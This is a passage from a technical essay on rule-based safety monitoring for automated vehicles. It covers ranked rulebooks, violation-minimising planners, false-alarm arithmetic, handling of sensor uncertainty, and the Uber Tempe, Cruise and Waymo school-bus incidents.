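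Chang and colleagues tested a ranking of their 19 rules against human judgement. Because 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they sorted the rules into groups, ranking safety above road layout and road layout above courtesy-like rules about predictable driving. In the dataset of human choices, this ranking matched people's choice of path 80.9% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a machine learning model trained on the choices. The typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

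In one scene where the rulebook and most people disagreed, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook favoured changing lanes to restore the clearance, while most people wanted the car to carry on because the pedestrians had caused the breach. Who closed the gap matters a great deal for an alarm, but a clearance score does not record it.

Xiao and colleagues use the ranking to test a completed drive. The drive fails only if their software can find another path that the car could physically have taken and that breaks the ranked rules less. This is a better basis for an alarm than a breach alone, because a driver who had no better option passes. However, the test requires data on how everyone else moved, which a system has only afterwards.

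### Planners that minimise violations

Two planners published in 2026 apply ranked rules while the car drives, and they differ on how strict the ranking should be.

Halder and colleagues keep it strict. A strict ranking has an awkward property with continuous scores: a difference of a thousandth of a metre on a high-ranked rule overrides any difference on the rules below. They therefore round each score into a small number of levels, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h can count as the same offence. The levels can then be packed into one number, much as hundreds, tens and units are packed into an ordinary number. For the broken-down vehicle, they rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third:

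| Path | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Packed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake without fully returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake and stay out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The packed score here is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. The multipliers are large enough that the lower-priority levels together can never outweigh one step in a higher-priority level, so an ordinary optimiser can just minimise the score.

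They tested this with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The usual method optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while it works on the next. It took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51% of the scenarios. The packed version took 0.38 seconds. Where both found a solution, the quality was nearly identical. The planner works in steps of 0.2 seconds, so the packed version would still need to be about twice as fast to produce a new plan at every step.

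*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner from the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics that gives up strict priority between rules for faster computation. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It multiplies the square of each tier's violation by a weight (10⁸, 10⁵, 100 and 1 respectively), adds some ordinary driving penalties, and minimises the total. A big enough comfort violation can therefore outweigh a small legal one. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.1 m/s adds 1,000 to the total, while a jolt 10 m/s³ beyond the comfort limit adds 10,000, so the planner would speed slightly to avoid the jolt.

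The planner makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds, which typically takes 28 milliseconds and at worst 104. In 150 complex scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic from US cities, it complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time. The recorded drives scored 93.7%, and two simpler planners 91.8% and 91.5%. But compared with the recorded drives, the planner's compliance was 2.3 points lower on the speed limit and 2.9 points lower on keeping off surfaces that cars can't cross, mostly in the hardest scenes.

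The best evidence that the ranking helped comes from a test without it. With equal weights for all four tiers, the shortfall against the recorded drives grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising every weight to 10⁸ gave a shortfall of 1.03 points, so heavier penalties without a ranking did not help.

Two more rules in the test measured how closely the planner followed the recorded path. The planner scored about 10 points lower on these, often because it had chosen a different lane or gap that was also legal. A monitor that treats recorded driving as the only nominal behaviour would count those choices as deviations.

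Both tests were simulations without sensor errors. The planners also assume that other vehicles will hold their speed, and ranking the rules does not correct a bad prediction.

### How often people break the rules

Ranking violations by importance does not show how many of them lead to harm. Xiao and colleagues point out that a car that always keeps the required clearance from everything cannot collide, but a car that breaks the clearance rule will not necessarily collide. How strongly a violation indicates danger depends on how common violations are.

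Rule violations are very common. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, scored drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset on two rules. For safe distance, they divided the gap to the vehicle ahead by the distance the car would cover in three seconds, and capped the result at 1. At 20 m/s the rule requires 60 metres, so a 45-metre gap scores 0.75. The average over 14.3 million data points was 0.867. Slightly more than half the drivers obeyed the rule throughout their recording, and about a fifth averaged below 0.75. Since a driver with nobody ahead scores 1, compliance among drivers who were following somebody must have been lower.

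For speed, Bogdoll and colleagues divided the limit by the driver's speed, leaving out anyone driving below 80% of the limit. The average score was 0.967, and drivers strictly obeyed the limit a little over 60% of the time. Scores below 0.75 were rare. They describe a score of 0.75 as 25% over the limit, but it means a third over. They suspect fines and enforcement explain why drivers respect speed limits more than distances.

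The figures depend heavily on the limits and on which vehicles are counted. In Hajieghrary and colleagues' 150 scenes from the same dataset, the recorded drives complied with the speed limit 99.5% of the time, the following-distance rule 85.9% of the time and the sideways-clearance rule 55% of the time. Those scores come from one vehicle per scene and include the time it spent in slow traffic. In the German motorway recordings described earlier, 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, although the required following distance was easy to meet.

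A system that raised an alarm for every breach of the three-second rule would flag nearly half of the drivers in Bogdoll and colleagues' data within seconds, yet hardly any of these drivers crashed during the recordings.

### Higher odds and false alarms

Violations can still be dangerous. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a large US project, recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors in their own cars. Studies that compare the seconds before a crash with ordinary stretches of driving in these recordings have linked speeding to higher odds of a crash.

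The odds ratio is the usual measure. In an invented example, speeding appears in 20 of 100 recordings that end in a crash and in 2 of 100 ordinary ones. The odds are 20 to 80 in the first group and 2 to 98 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 12. Even a real ratio of that size would not prove that speeding caused the crashes, because people who speed may also be tired, angry or late. A warning system does not have to identify the cause, but its designers need to know how many of its alarms will come before something bad, and they cannot calculate that from the odds ratio alone.

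Another invented example shows why. Divide driving into short intervals. In 5% of them the driver breaks a rule. One interval in 10,000 comes just before a conflict, meaning a near miss or worse, and in 90% of those the driver has broken a rule first. In a million intervals:

| | Conflict follows | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 90 | 49,910 | 50,000 |
| No rule broken | 10 | 949,990 | 950,000 |
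| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The chance of a conflict after a violation is 90 in 50,000, or 0.18%. That is 18 times the average of 0.01% and about 170 times the chance in intervals without a violation. By the standards of accident research, this would be a very good predictor. Yet 49,910 of the 50,000 alarms, or 99.8%, are not followed by a conflict. If each interval lasts ten seconds, the driver hears 18 alarms an hour, and about once every 31 hours an alarm is followed by a conflict.

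The factor of 18 is 90% divided by 5%. A rule that drivers break in half of all intervals could at most double the risk estimate, even if every conflict followed a violation. This is a strong reason to set alarm limits well beyond the legal ones. Suppose a stricter threshold flags only 1,000 of the million intervals and still catches 50 of the 100 conflicts. One alarm in 20 would then be justified, which a driver might tolerate, but the system would miss half of the conflicts.

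How much the false alarms matter depends on what the system does in response. A system that braked at each one would be unusable, and most drivers would switch off one that chimed 18 times an hour. A planner that rejects its own rule-breaking plans can have the same error rate and do little harm, because it can usually choose another plan without anyone in the car noticing. Someone reviewing a fleet's records may not consider the alarms false, because the drivers did break the rule. A mine manager, for example, may want to know about it whether or not a truck nearly hit another.

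### Lawful driving that is dangerous

In the ten remaining conflicts in the table, nobody broke a rule first, so no threshold on rule violations could detect them. One of them may involve a driver doing the legal 30 km/h on ice, if the rules leave out the road surface.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which obeying the law may add to the danger. On a motorway with a limit of 65 mph, most people drive at 80. An automated car at 65 obeys the limit, but the traffic behind approaches it at 15 mph, or nearly 7 m/s, so a driver 100 metres back has about 15 seconds to brake or change lanes. At 80 the automated car would match the traffic but break the law, and any crash would be more violent. Wongpiromsarn says either choice could increase the risk of an accident. A monitor that checks speeds would flag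 the cars doing 80 but not the automated car, which they have to get round.

One remedy is a rule about keeping up with traffic. Halder and colleagues include such a rule among their 12, but rank it below the speed limit, so their car would stay at 65. Chang and colleagues suggest changing the order of the rules to suit the context. At a busy junction, for example, hesitation can confuse other drivers, so predictable driving should rank higher.

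Wongpiromsarn's own approach is to estimate how other road users would respond to each plan and to give each rule a tolerance, so that only risk above the tolerance counts as a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a collision on this stretch is 3 in a million at 65 mph and 2 in a million at 80. If the tolerance is 5 in a million, both plans satisfy the collision rule equally well, so the car obeys the speed limit and drives at 65. If the tolerance is 2.5 in a million, driving at 65 violates the collision rule, which ranks highest, so the car drives at 80. The rules and their order are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the tolerance decides whether the car breaks the law.

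## When the measurements are uncertain

A tolerance for risk helps only if the system tracks how wrong its measurements might be, and a yes-or-no rule check discards that information. In the earlier RSS example, two cars travelling at 20 m/s must be at least 56.5 metres apart. The check passes in the same way whether a sensor measures 58 metres or 90 metres.

Suppose the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. This figure is invented; a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would be much more accurate, and a single camera might be less accurate. The reading is 0.75 standard deviations above the limit, so unless the system has other information about the gap, there is a 23% chance that the true gap is too short. At 90 metres the chance is practically zero. Both readings are reduced to "pass", so no later stage can recover the difference.

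Measurement errors can also change the verdict when nothing on the road has changed. If the true gap is exactly 56.5 metres, each reading is as likely to fall below the limit as above it. With ten readings a second and independent errors, half of the readings on average reverse the previous verdict, so the alarm switches on or off about five times a second. This is a simple form of the instability criticised in the 2013 Inria report.

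Engineers can suppress the flicker without modelling uncertainty, for example by starting the alarm below 56.5 metres and stopping it only above 60. At the same true gap, the alarm then switches less than once a second. But a steady alarm can still be wrong. If the sensor always reads two metres too long, a car at 55 metres will repeatedly pass the check. Averaging ten independent readings would cut the standard deviation from 2 metres to 0.6, but it would not reduce an error that all ten share.

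The limit depends on measurements too. If the ego vehicle overestimates its own speed by 1 m/s, the required gap grows by about 6.5 metres, with 1 metre from the reaction and 5.5 from the braking. Many systems measure the relative speed of the car ahead and add their own speed to it. The same error then enters both braking terms and partly cancels out, so the required gap grows by only 4 metres. A monitor that allows for errors therefore has to account for which of them occur together.

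### Noise, wrong labels and missed objects

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes uncertainty about an object's state, its class and its existence. In a rule-based system, a noisy distance or speed measurement changes the calculated margin by which a rule holds. Misclassifying an object can lead the vehicle to apply the wrong rule. A missed object triggers no rule, while a ghost object, which the sensors report although nothing is there, triggers a rule unnecessarily.

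A wrong class can defeat a system that detects the object in good time. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it expected her to go:

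| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
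| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The class affected the predicted path in two ways. First, it determined the goal that the software assumed. The software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, but it assumed no goal for an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Second, whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object with no history of movement. When it classified her consistently as a vehicle or as a bicycle for a moment, it had some history to use but still expected her to travel along the left lane.

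The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, a fault in the model of the road rather than in the sensors. Classifying her correctly and consistently might still have helped, because the software could predict such a crossing from the movement of someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

The sensors found the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left enough time to stop. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and the increase in braking to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 20 m/s, roughly the Uber car's speed, needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. But the software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

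### Allowing for the worst case

The simplest way to handle uncertain measurements is to assume the largest plausible error. If the gap might be 6 metres shorter than the reading, the monitor requires a reading of 62.5 metres instead of 56.5.

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates this for controllers in general. Its example is a heater that has to keep a pool between 30°C and 40°C, with a thermometer that may be wrong by up to 3 degrees. At a reading of 29, the true temperature could be anything from 26 to 32. The original controller may raise it by 11 degrees, which would take water at 32 up to 43. Only a rise of between 4 and 8 degrees is safe across the range, so the software rewrites the controller to choose from those rises.

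It first looks for an action that the original controller would have allowed at every possible temperature. If there is none, it looks for any of the controller's actions that keeps the pool within its limits. Both searches fail when the measurement error is too large. If the thermometer could be wrong by more than 5 degrees, the possible temperatures would span more than the ten-degree safe range, so no single action could be safe for all of them. The developer then has to buy a better sensor or relax the requirement.

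The guarantee assumes that the error never exceeds the stated bound, and a bell curve has no bound. With the invented 2-metre standard deviation, a reading is more than 6 metres too long about once in 740 readings, or every 74 seconds at ten readings a second. The margin also produces many more false alarms:

| True gap | Readings that raise an alarm, no margin | Readings that raise an alarm, 6 m margin |
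|---|---|---|
| 54.5 m (too short) | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 56.5 m (just long enough) | 50% | 99.9% |
| 58.5 m | 16% | 98% |
| 60.5 m | 2% | 84% |
| 64.5 m | under 0.01% | 16% |

The margin almost eliminates missed violations, but a driver with four metres to spare now triggers an alarm on five readings out of six.

False alarms can also lead developers to weaken a system's emergency response. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. In Tempe, the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber's worry may have been reasonable, but a system that raises fewer false alarms has less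 need for such a delay.

### Actions that are safe in every possible scene

The same idea works for classes as well as numbers. *PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), applies it to RSS. The method replaces the single scene detected by the sensors with a set of credible scenes, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them.

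*Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a slide deck by Czarnecki that predates the paper, explains how to build the set. A distance of 58 metres becomes an interval, say 52 to 64, and a class becomes a broader one, so "car" might become "something blocking the lane". The software then recalculates everything that depends on these values, including the minimum gap. An error is harmless if it leaves the set of safe actions unchanged. For example, mistaking a van for a car of the same size and speed may not matter.

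A car that detects something in its lane but cannot identify it can stop, which is safe whether the object is a parked lorry or a moving car. To follow the object instead, the car has to know that the object is a moving vehicle. Czarnecki therefore requires more certainty about whether something is blocking the lane than about whether it is a moving vehicle. When the system judges whether the lane is blocked, its probability of error must be at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and the distance must be correct to within 5 cm, all the time. When it distinguishes a moving vehicle from a static obstruction, the limits are one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) and 25 cm, and it has to meet them only 90% of the time.

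These targets are severe in the 56.5-metre example. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, a reading would have to exceed about 64 metres to leave a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a violation, and about 68.5 metres to leave a one-in-a-billion chance. The second figure is also valid only if the bell curve is accurate six standard deviations from its centre, and a developer would need billions of readings to check that. Czarnecki concluded that machine learning could not then be assured to the level that collision avoidance requires, and that it was more useful for reducing risk further ahead.

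The method would have prevented one of the failures in Tempe. As long as "pedestrian" remained a credible class, the car would have had to choose an action that was safe whether the object was a person crossing or a vehicle in the next lane, which meant slowing down. This works only if the list of credible scenes includes a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

A less absolute version lets the developer choose how much risk to accept. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) calculate an RSS distance whose probability of being too short is at most a chosen threshold. In the running example, a 5% threshold requires a reading of at least about 59.8 metres, so the 58-metre reading fails, but it would pass at 25%. The single threshold covers the sensors and the planner together, so the developer does not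 have to set a separate safety requirement for each and then work out their combined effect.

### Intervals and probabilities in temporal logic

When a rule covers several seconds, the uncertainty has to be carried through the formula. Interval temporal logic does this by treating every measurement as a range, which makes the robustness score a range too. The rule holds if the whole range is at or above zero, and the driver has broken it if the whole range is below zero. Otherwise the verdict is "undefined".

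The earlier series of gaps had margins of +6, +3, −1, −4, −2 and +2 metres. If each measurement could be wrong by 2 metres either way, the worst margin lies between −6 and −2, which is a definite violation. If each could be wrong by 5 metres, it lies between −9 and +1, and the verdict is undefined. The verdict is also undefined for a reading of 58 metres that could be wrong by 4 metres, since the limit is 56.5 metres.

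Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) derive the ranges from data in *pacSTL* instead of asking an engineer for them. For a simulated quadrotor drone, they generated 1,500 flights with random starting conditions and disturbances, and fitted an ellipsoid around the drone's possible states at each moment. They used another 1,500 flights to calculate that a new flight would stay inside all the ellipsoids at least 90.9% of the time, with a one-in-a-billion chance that this figure is too high. The software then finds the best and worst score for each condition inside the ellipsoids and combines these scores according to the formula.

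The rule required the drone to stay below 1.5 metres, to stay above 0.85 metres after the first second, and to avoid moving and rotating fast at the same time. The ellipsoid method gave a robustness between 0.035 and 0.131. This whole range is positive, so the rule holds for at least 90.9% of flights. Calculating the robustness directly from whole flights gave a narrower range, 0.063 to 0.120, which covered at least 97.8% of them. The direct method took 6.6 seconds, mostly to generate flights, while the ellipsoid method took 0.4. The direct method also needs new flights whenever the rule changes, and the ellipsoid method does not.

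Krasowski and colleagues also monitored a simulated head-on encounter between two ships. The method suits RSS in principle, because it handles linear or quadratic conditions and the minimum gap is quadratic in the two speeds. However, a guarantee that may fail for one trajectory in eleven is weak for road traffic. The guarantee also assumes that disturbances during use come from the same distribution as those in the training flights, and the experiments never changed that distribution.

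Ranges can also be much wider than necessary. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) describes the usual calculation, which replaces each operation in a formula with its interval version because the narrowest correct range is often too hard to compute. Suppose the ego vehicle's speed could be wrong by 1 m/s and the system uses it to work out the speed of the car ahead, so the same error affects both speeds. The true RSS limit then lies between 52.6 and 60.6 metres. If the calculation treats the two speeds as unrelated, it combines the highest speed for one car with the lowest for the other, and the range becomes 47.6 to 65.6 metres. The result for a measured gap of 62 metres would then be undefined, even though the gap is long enough.

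Probabilistic temporal logic replaces "the gap is at least 56.5 metres" with "the probability that the gap is at least 56.5 metres is at least 99%". The 58-metre reading fails this condition because the probability is only 77%. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, point out that each such condition is still either true or false, and that the extra layer of probability makes formulas harder to explain. The engineer also has to decide whether the 99% applies to each moment or to the whole period. A 99% probability of a safe gap at each of 100 moments gives only a 37% probability of a safe gap throughout if the errors are independent, but 99% if one shared error affects every reading.

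*SENTIL* (2026) presents a monitor for rules of this kind. In one test at a congested junction, a vehicle stayed within 0.3 metres of its intended path and so passed a check with a fixed limit. The probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds had fallen to 94%, below the required 99%, because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain. This warning is useful, but the fixed limit applied only to the vehicle's path. A fixed limit on the distance to pedestrians might also have raised an alarm, so the test is better evidence for including pedestrians in the checks than for using probabilities. The 94% also depends on how well the software models pedestrians' movements.

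Monitoring speed is less of an obstacle than it was. SENTIL was 74 times faster than a monitor built on an existing tool. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it checked 60 rules 85 times a second through a two-hour drive on real roads without missing a deadline.

### Bounds from past errors

Worst-case margins need a bound on the error, and probabilities need a distribution. Conformal prediction needs neither in advance, because it uses a record of past errors. Suppose an engineer compares 99 readings with the true gap and records how much each one overstated it. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest, for example 3.4 metres, as the bound. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 95 of those places are at or below the bound, so the error will be no larger than 3.4 metres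 with a probability of at least 95%. With a reading of 58 metres, the true gap is at least 54.6 metres at that confidence, which isn't enough to pass the 56.5-metre rule.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineer might have collected. If the set is an unlucky one, the bound is too small for as long as the car uses it. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives a stricter bound for a single fixed set by taking an error further up the ranking. This adjustment shrinks as the set grows. By the paper's formula, being 99% sure of a 95% bound takes more than 920 past errors. With the same confidence, a 99.9% bound requires about 2.3 million.

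The calculation also requires the errors to be independent. A sensor that follows one lorry for a minute at ten readings a second produces 600 errors, but if the lorry's odd shape causes most of them, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 600.

Other recent monitors apply the method to images. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to classify driving scenes as safe or unsafe. The output can be either label, both or neither, and "both" works much like "undefined" in interval logic. An overall guarantee of 95% would be nearly useless, because if one scene in twenty is unsafe, a monitor that calls every scene safe is right 95% of the time. The monitor therefore sets a separate threshold for each label, so that the guarantee also applies to unsafe scenes on their own. It then adjusts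 the thresholds to the scene, because some dangers are easier to recognise than others.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses only camera images to check temporal logic rules about what has happened so far. Its monitor predicts scores for a fixed set of building blocks, and one calibration covers every rule built from them. Normally each new rule would need its own training and calibration. The paper compares this monitor with a simpler one that predicts only the current values and assembles the history itself. In a test with a pedestrian at a crossroads, the simpler monitor gave tighter bounds for rules over short periods, but the building-block monitor gave bounds up to four times tighter for rules over long periods.

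Conformal prediction can also replace a single class with a set of possible classes. Manas and colleagues describe a method that makes these sets consistent with background knowledge about where road users are and what they are doing. On two datasets of recorded driving, it made the sets up to 80% smaller while keeping the guarantee. Smaller sets matter because a cautious monitor has to apply the rules for every class in the set. This is manageable for "pedestrian or cyclist", but if the set also included "vehicle", "animal" and "plastic bag", the car would stop for almost anything.

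All of these guarantees depend on future errors resembling past ones. If an engineer collects the errors in dry weather, the bound may be far too small in fog, and the calculation will not show this. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) was an early application to temporal logic rules, and *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addressed conditions that change after calibration. A developer can widen the bound to allow for such a change, but has to decide how large a change to cover.

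### Objects that the sensors miss

The methods described so far do little for an object the sensors fail to report, because there is no distance to widen and no class to broaden. Repeated observation may help. If a sensor detects a pedestrian 90% of the time on each look, and its failures are independent, it misses the pedestrian three times in a row only once in a thousand. But if the pedestrian is wearing black on an unlit road, all three looks may fail for the same reason.

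*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) builds on this idea for robots. It uses the probability of detecting an unsafe area at each position relative to the robot to derive a bound on how far the robot can safely travel. The bound improves as the robot collects more observations, but it depends on the detection probabilities being accurate. For cars, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) proposes testing whether the software's confidence about an object becomes high, and stays high, while the car is still further away than its stopping distance. A sudden drop in confidence could otherwise end braking too early.

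A rule can also account for missing information. The RSS principle on limited visibility and the German motorway speed rule both require a vehicle to drive as if someone might be on any stretch of road it cannot see. This covers a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, but not one whom the cameras record clearly and the software fails to detect.

The 2014 survey's claim that rule-based systems cannot account for uncertainty in the data is therefore no longer true in general. Explicit rules can take ranges, probabilities and sets of classes as inputs, and monitors can evaluate them while a vehicle is driving. The claim is still true of a plain check against a fixed limit, and largely true of objects that the software misses in plain view. Rules are at no special disadvantage with missed objects, because a Bayesian model that estimates each driver's intention cannot do so for somebody its sensors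 never reported. Such a model also needs realistic error figures for the drivers it does detect.

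## When the rules are wrong or incomplete

Suppose a lidar measures the gap to the car in front as 45 metres, accurate to the centimetre, and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. Whether that gap is enough still depends on how hard the ego vehicle will be able to brake, which no distance sensor can measure. Better sensors reduce data uncertainty but not model uncertainty. A rule set can describe driving wrongly because a limit is wrong, no rule covers the context, a rule lacks an exception, or a rule depends on a legal term with no fixed meaning.

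### Braking at 4 or at 6 m/s²

The RSS minimum gap is 56.5 metres if we assume that the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². If it brakes at 6 m/s² and nothing else changes, its braking distance falls from 60.5 to 40.3 metres and the minimum gap falls to 36.3 metres. The measured gap of 45 metres is therefore 11.5 metres too short at 4 m/s² but 8.7 metres longer than required at 6 m/s².

Either figure is defensible. Hasuo describes this parameter as the hardest comfortable braking, so it depends partly on what passengers will tolerate. It also has to be physically possible, and a car that easily reaches 6 m/s² on dry asphalt may struggle to reach 4 on a wet road with worn tyres. Hasuo treats the parameters as static, with values taken from traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle's specification. The formula therefore includes no way to choose the right value as the weather changes.

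Overestimating the ego vehicle's braking is far more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the monitor is set for braking at 6 m/s² and the vehicle keeps exactly 36.3 metres back, but a slippery road limits it to 4 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the ego vehicle hits it at 12.7 m/s (46 km/h), having passed every check until then. If the monitor is instead set for 4 m/s² and the vehicle could manage 6, it keeps 20 metres more than it needs. The longer gap encourages other drivers to cut in and, with cars five metres long, reduces the lane's capacity at this speed from about 1,740 to 1,170 cars an hour.

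### "Sufficient distance"

Sometimes a limit is uncertain because the law never set one. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" behind another vehicle to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. Software needs a number, and there are several to choose from. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h):

| Where the figure comes from | Gap |
|---|---|
| RSS, with the parameters used so far | 102.75 m |
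| French highway code | 60 m |
| German scale of fines | 27 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues' test settings | 11 m |

The French code also requires a sufficient distance, but sets the minimum at what the car covers in two seconds. In Germany, the scale of fines for tailgating above 80 km/h starts when the gap in metres is less than a quarter of the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, a driver 50 metres behind the next car breaks the French rule, but has twice the gap at which the German scale starts. The two-second minimum makes the French rule precise, but it is still a limit that somebody chose.

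Other legal terms have no number attached. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and turned the relevant ones into a program that a car can query to find which rules apply. The program labels each action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. The Code legally requires drivers to be considerate, but Collenette and colleagues did not define consideration because they judged it too difficult for their project.

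They then put two simulated cars through a simple driving test. One followed all the advice. The other, which they call "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts", and it turned right in front of oncoming traffic and stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car. Collenette and colleagues would fail it for driving without care or consideration. Those duties are also "musts", so the car was obeying only the "musts" specific enough for a program to carry out. The researchers suggest that following the specific recommendations can stand in for the vague duties. This is sensible, but it helps only in situations that a recommendation covers.

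### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after an impact is normally correct, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But if somebody is under the car, pulling over is wrong because it could kill them.

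According to Cruise's recall report of November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles, the software mistook the collision for a side impact and therefore pulled over when it should have remained stationary. A correct classification might have kept the car where it was, so the failure was due in large part to misperception and not only to a bad rule.

The rule still made the error more dangerous than it had to be, because the type of impact is a poor guide to whether anybody is under the car or close to its wheels. A more cautious rule would let the car move after an impact only once the software had accounted for every person it had recently detected nearby. That rule could have kept the car still despite the misclassification, provided the software had not already dropped the woman from its records. It would also leave cars blocking the road after trivial scrapes whenever a bystander walked out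 of view, and somebody would have to decide how many blocked roads to accept for that protection.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

Waymo explained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that its cars have features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). If the software determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, the car could move off to clear the path. Not holding up a bus is a good rule, but it needed an exception for a bus with children getting on or off.

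These features had existed for some time before the problem appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software sometimes concluded that the car was impeding somebody when it should have stayed stopped. The remedy prevents the software from ranking "get out of the way" above "remain stationary" at a school bus. A rulebook makes this kind of reordering explicit. Waymo's report does not specify whether engineers wrote these features by hand, so the case is evidence that context-dependent rules are hard to satisfy, whatever type of software is used.

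The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. The company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo said it believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance, in a statement quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025).

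Austin's school district had by then documented 19 violations. It asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether the company had done so or planned to. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote in its letter that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, and that in one incident a student was still in the road. The rollout finished only on 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without the final version.

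That explanation cannot account for the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to report the car and an authority to act on the report, and the months since March include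 the summer holidays.

### Closed lanes and police officers

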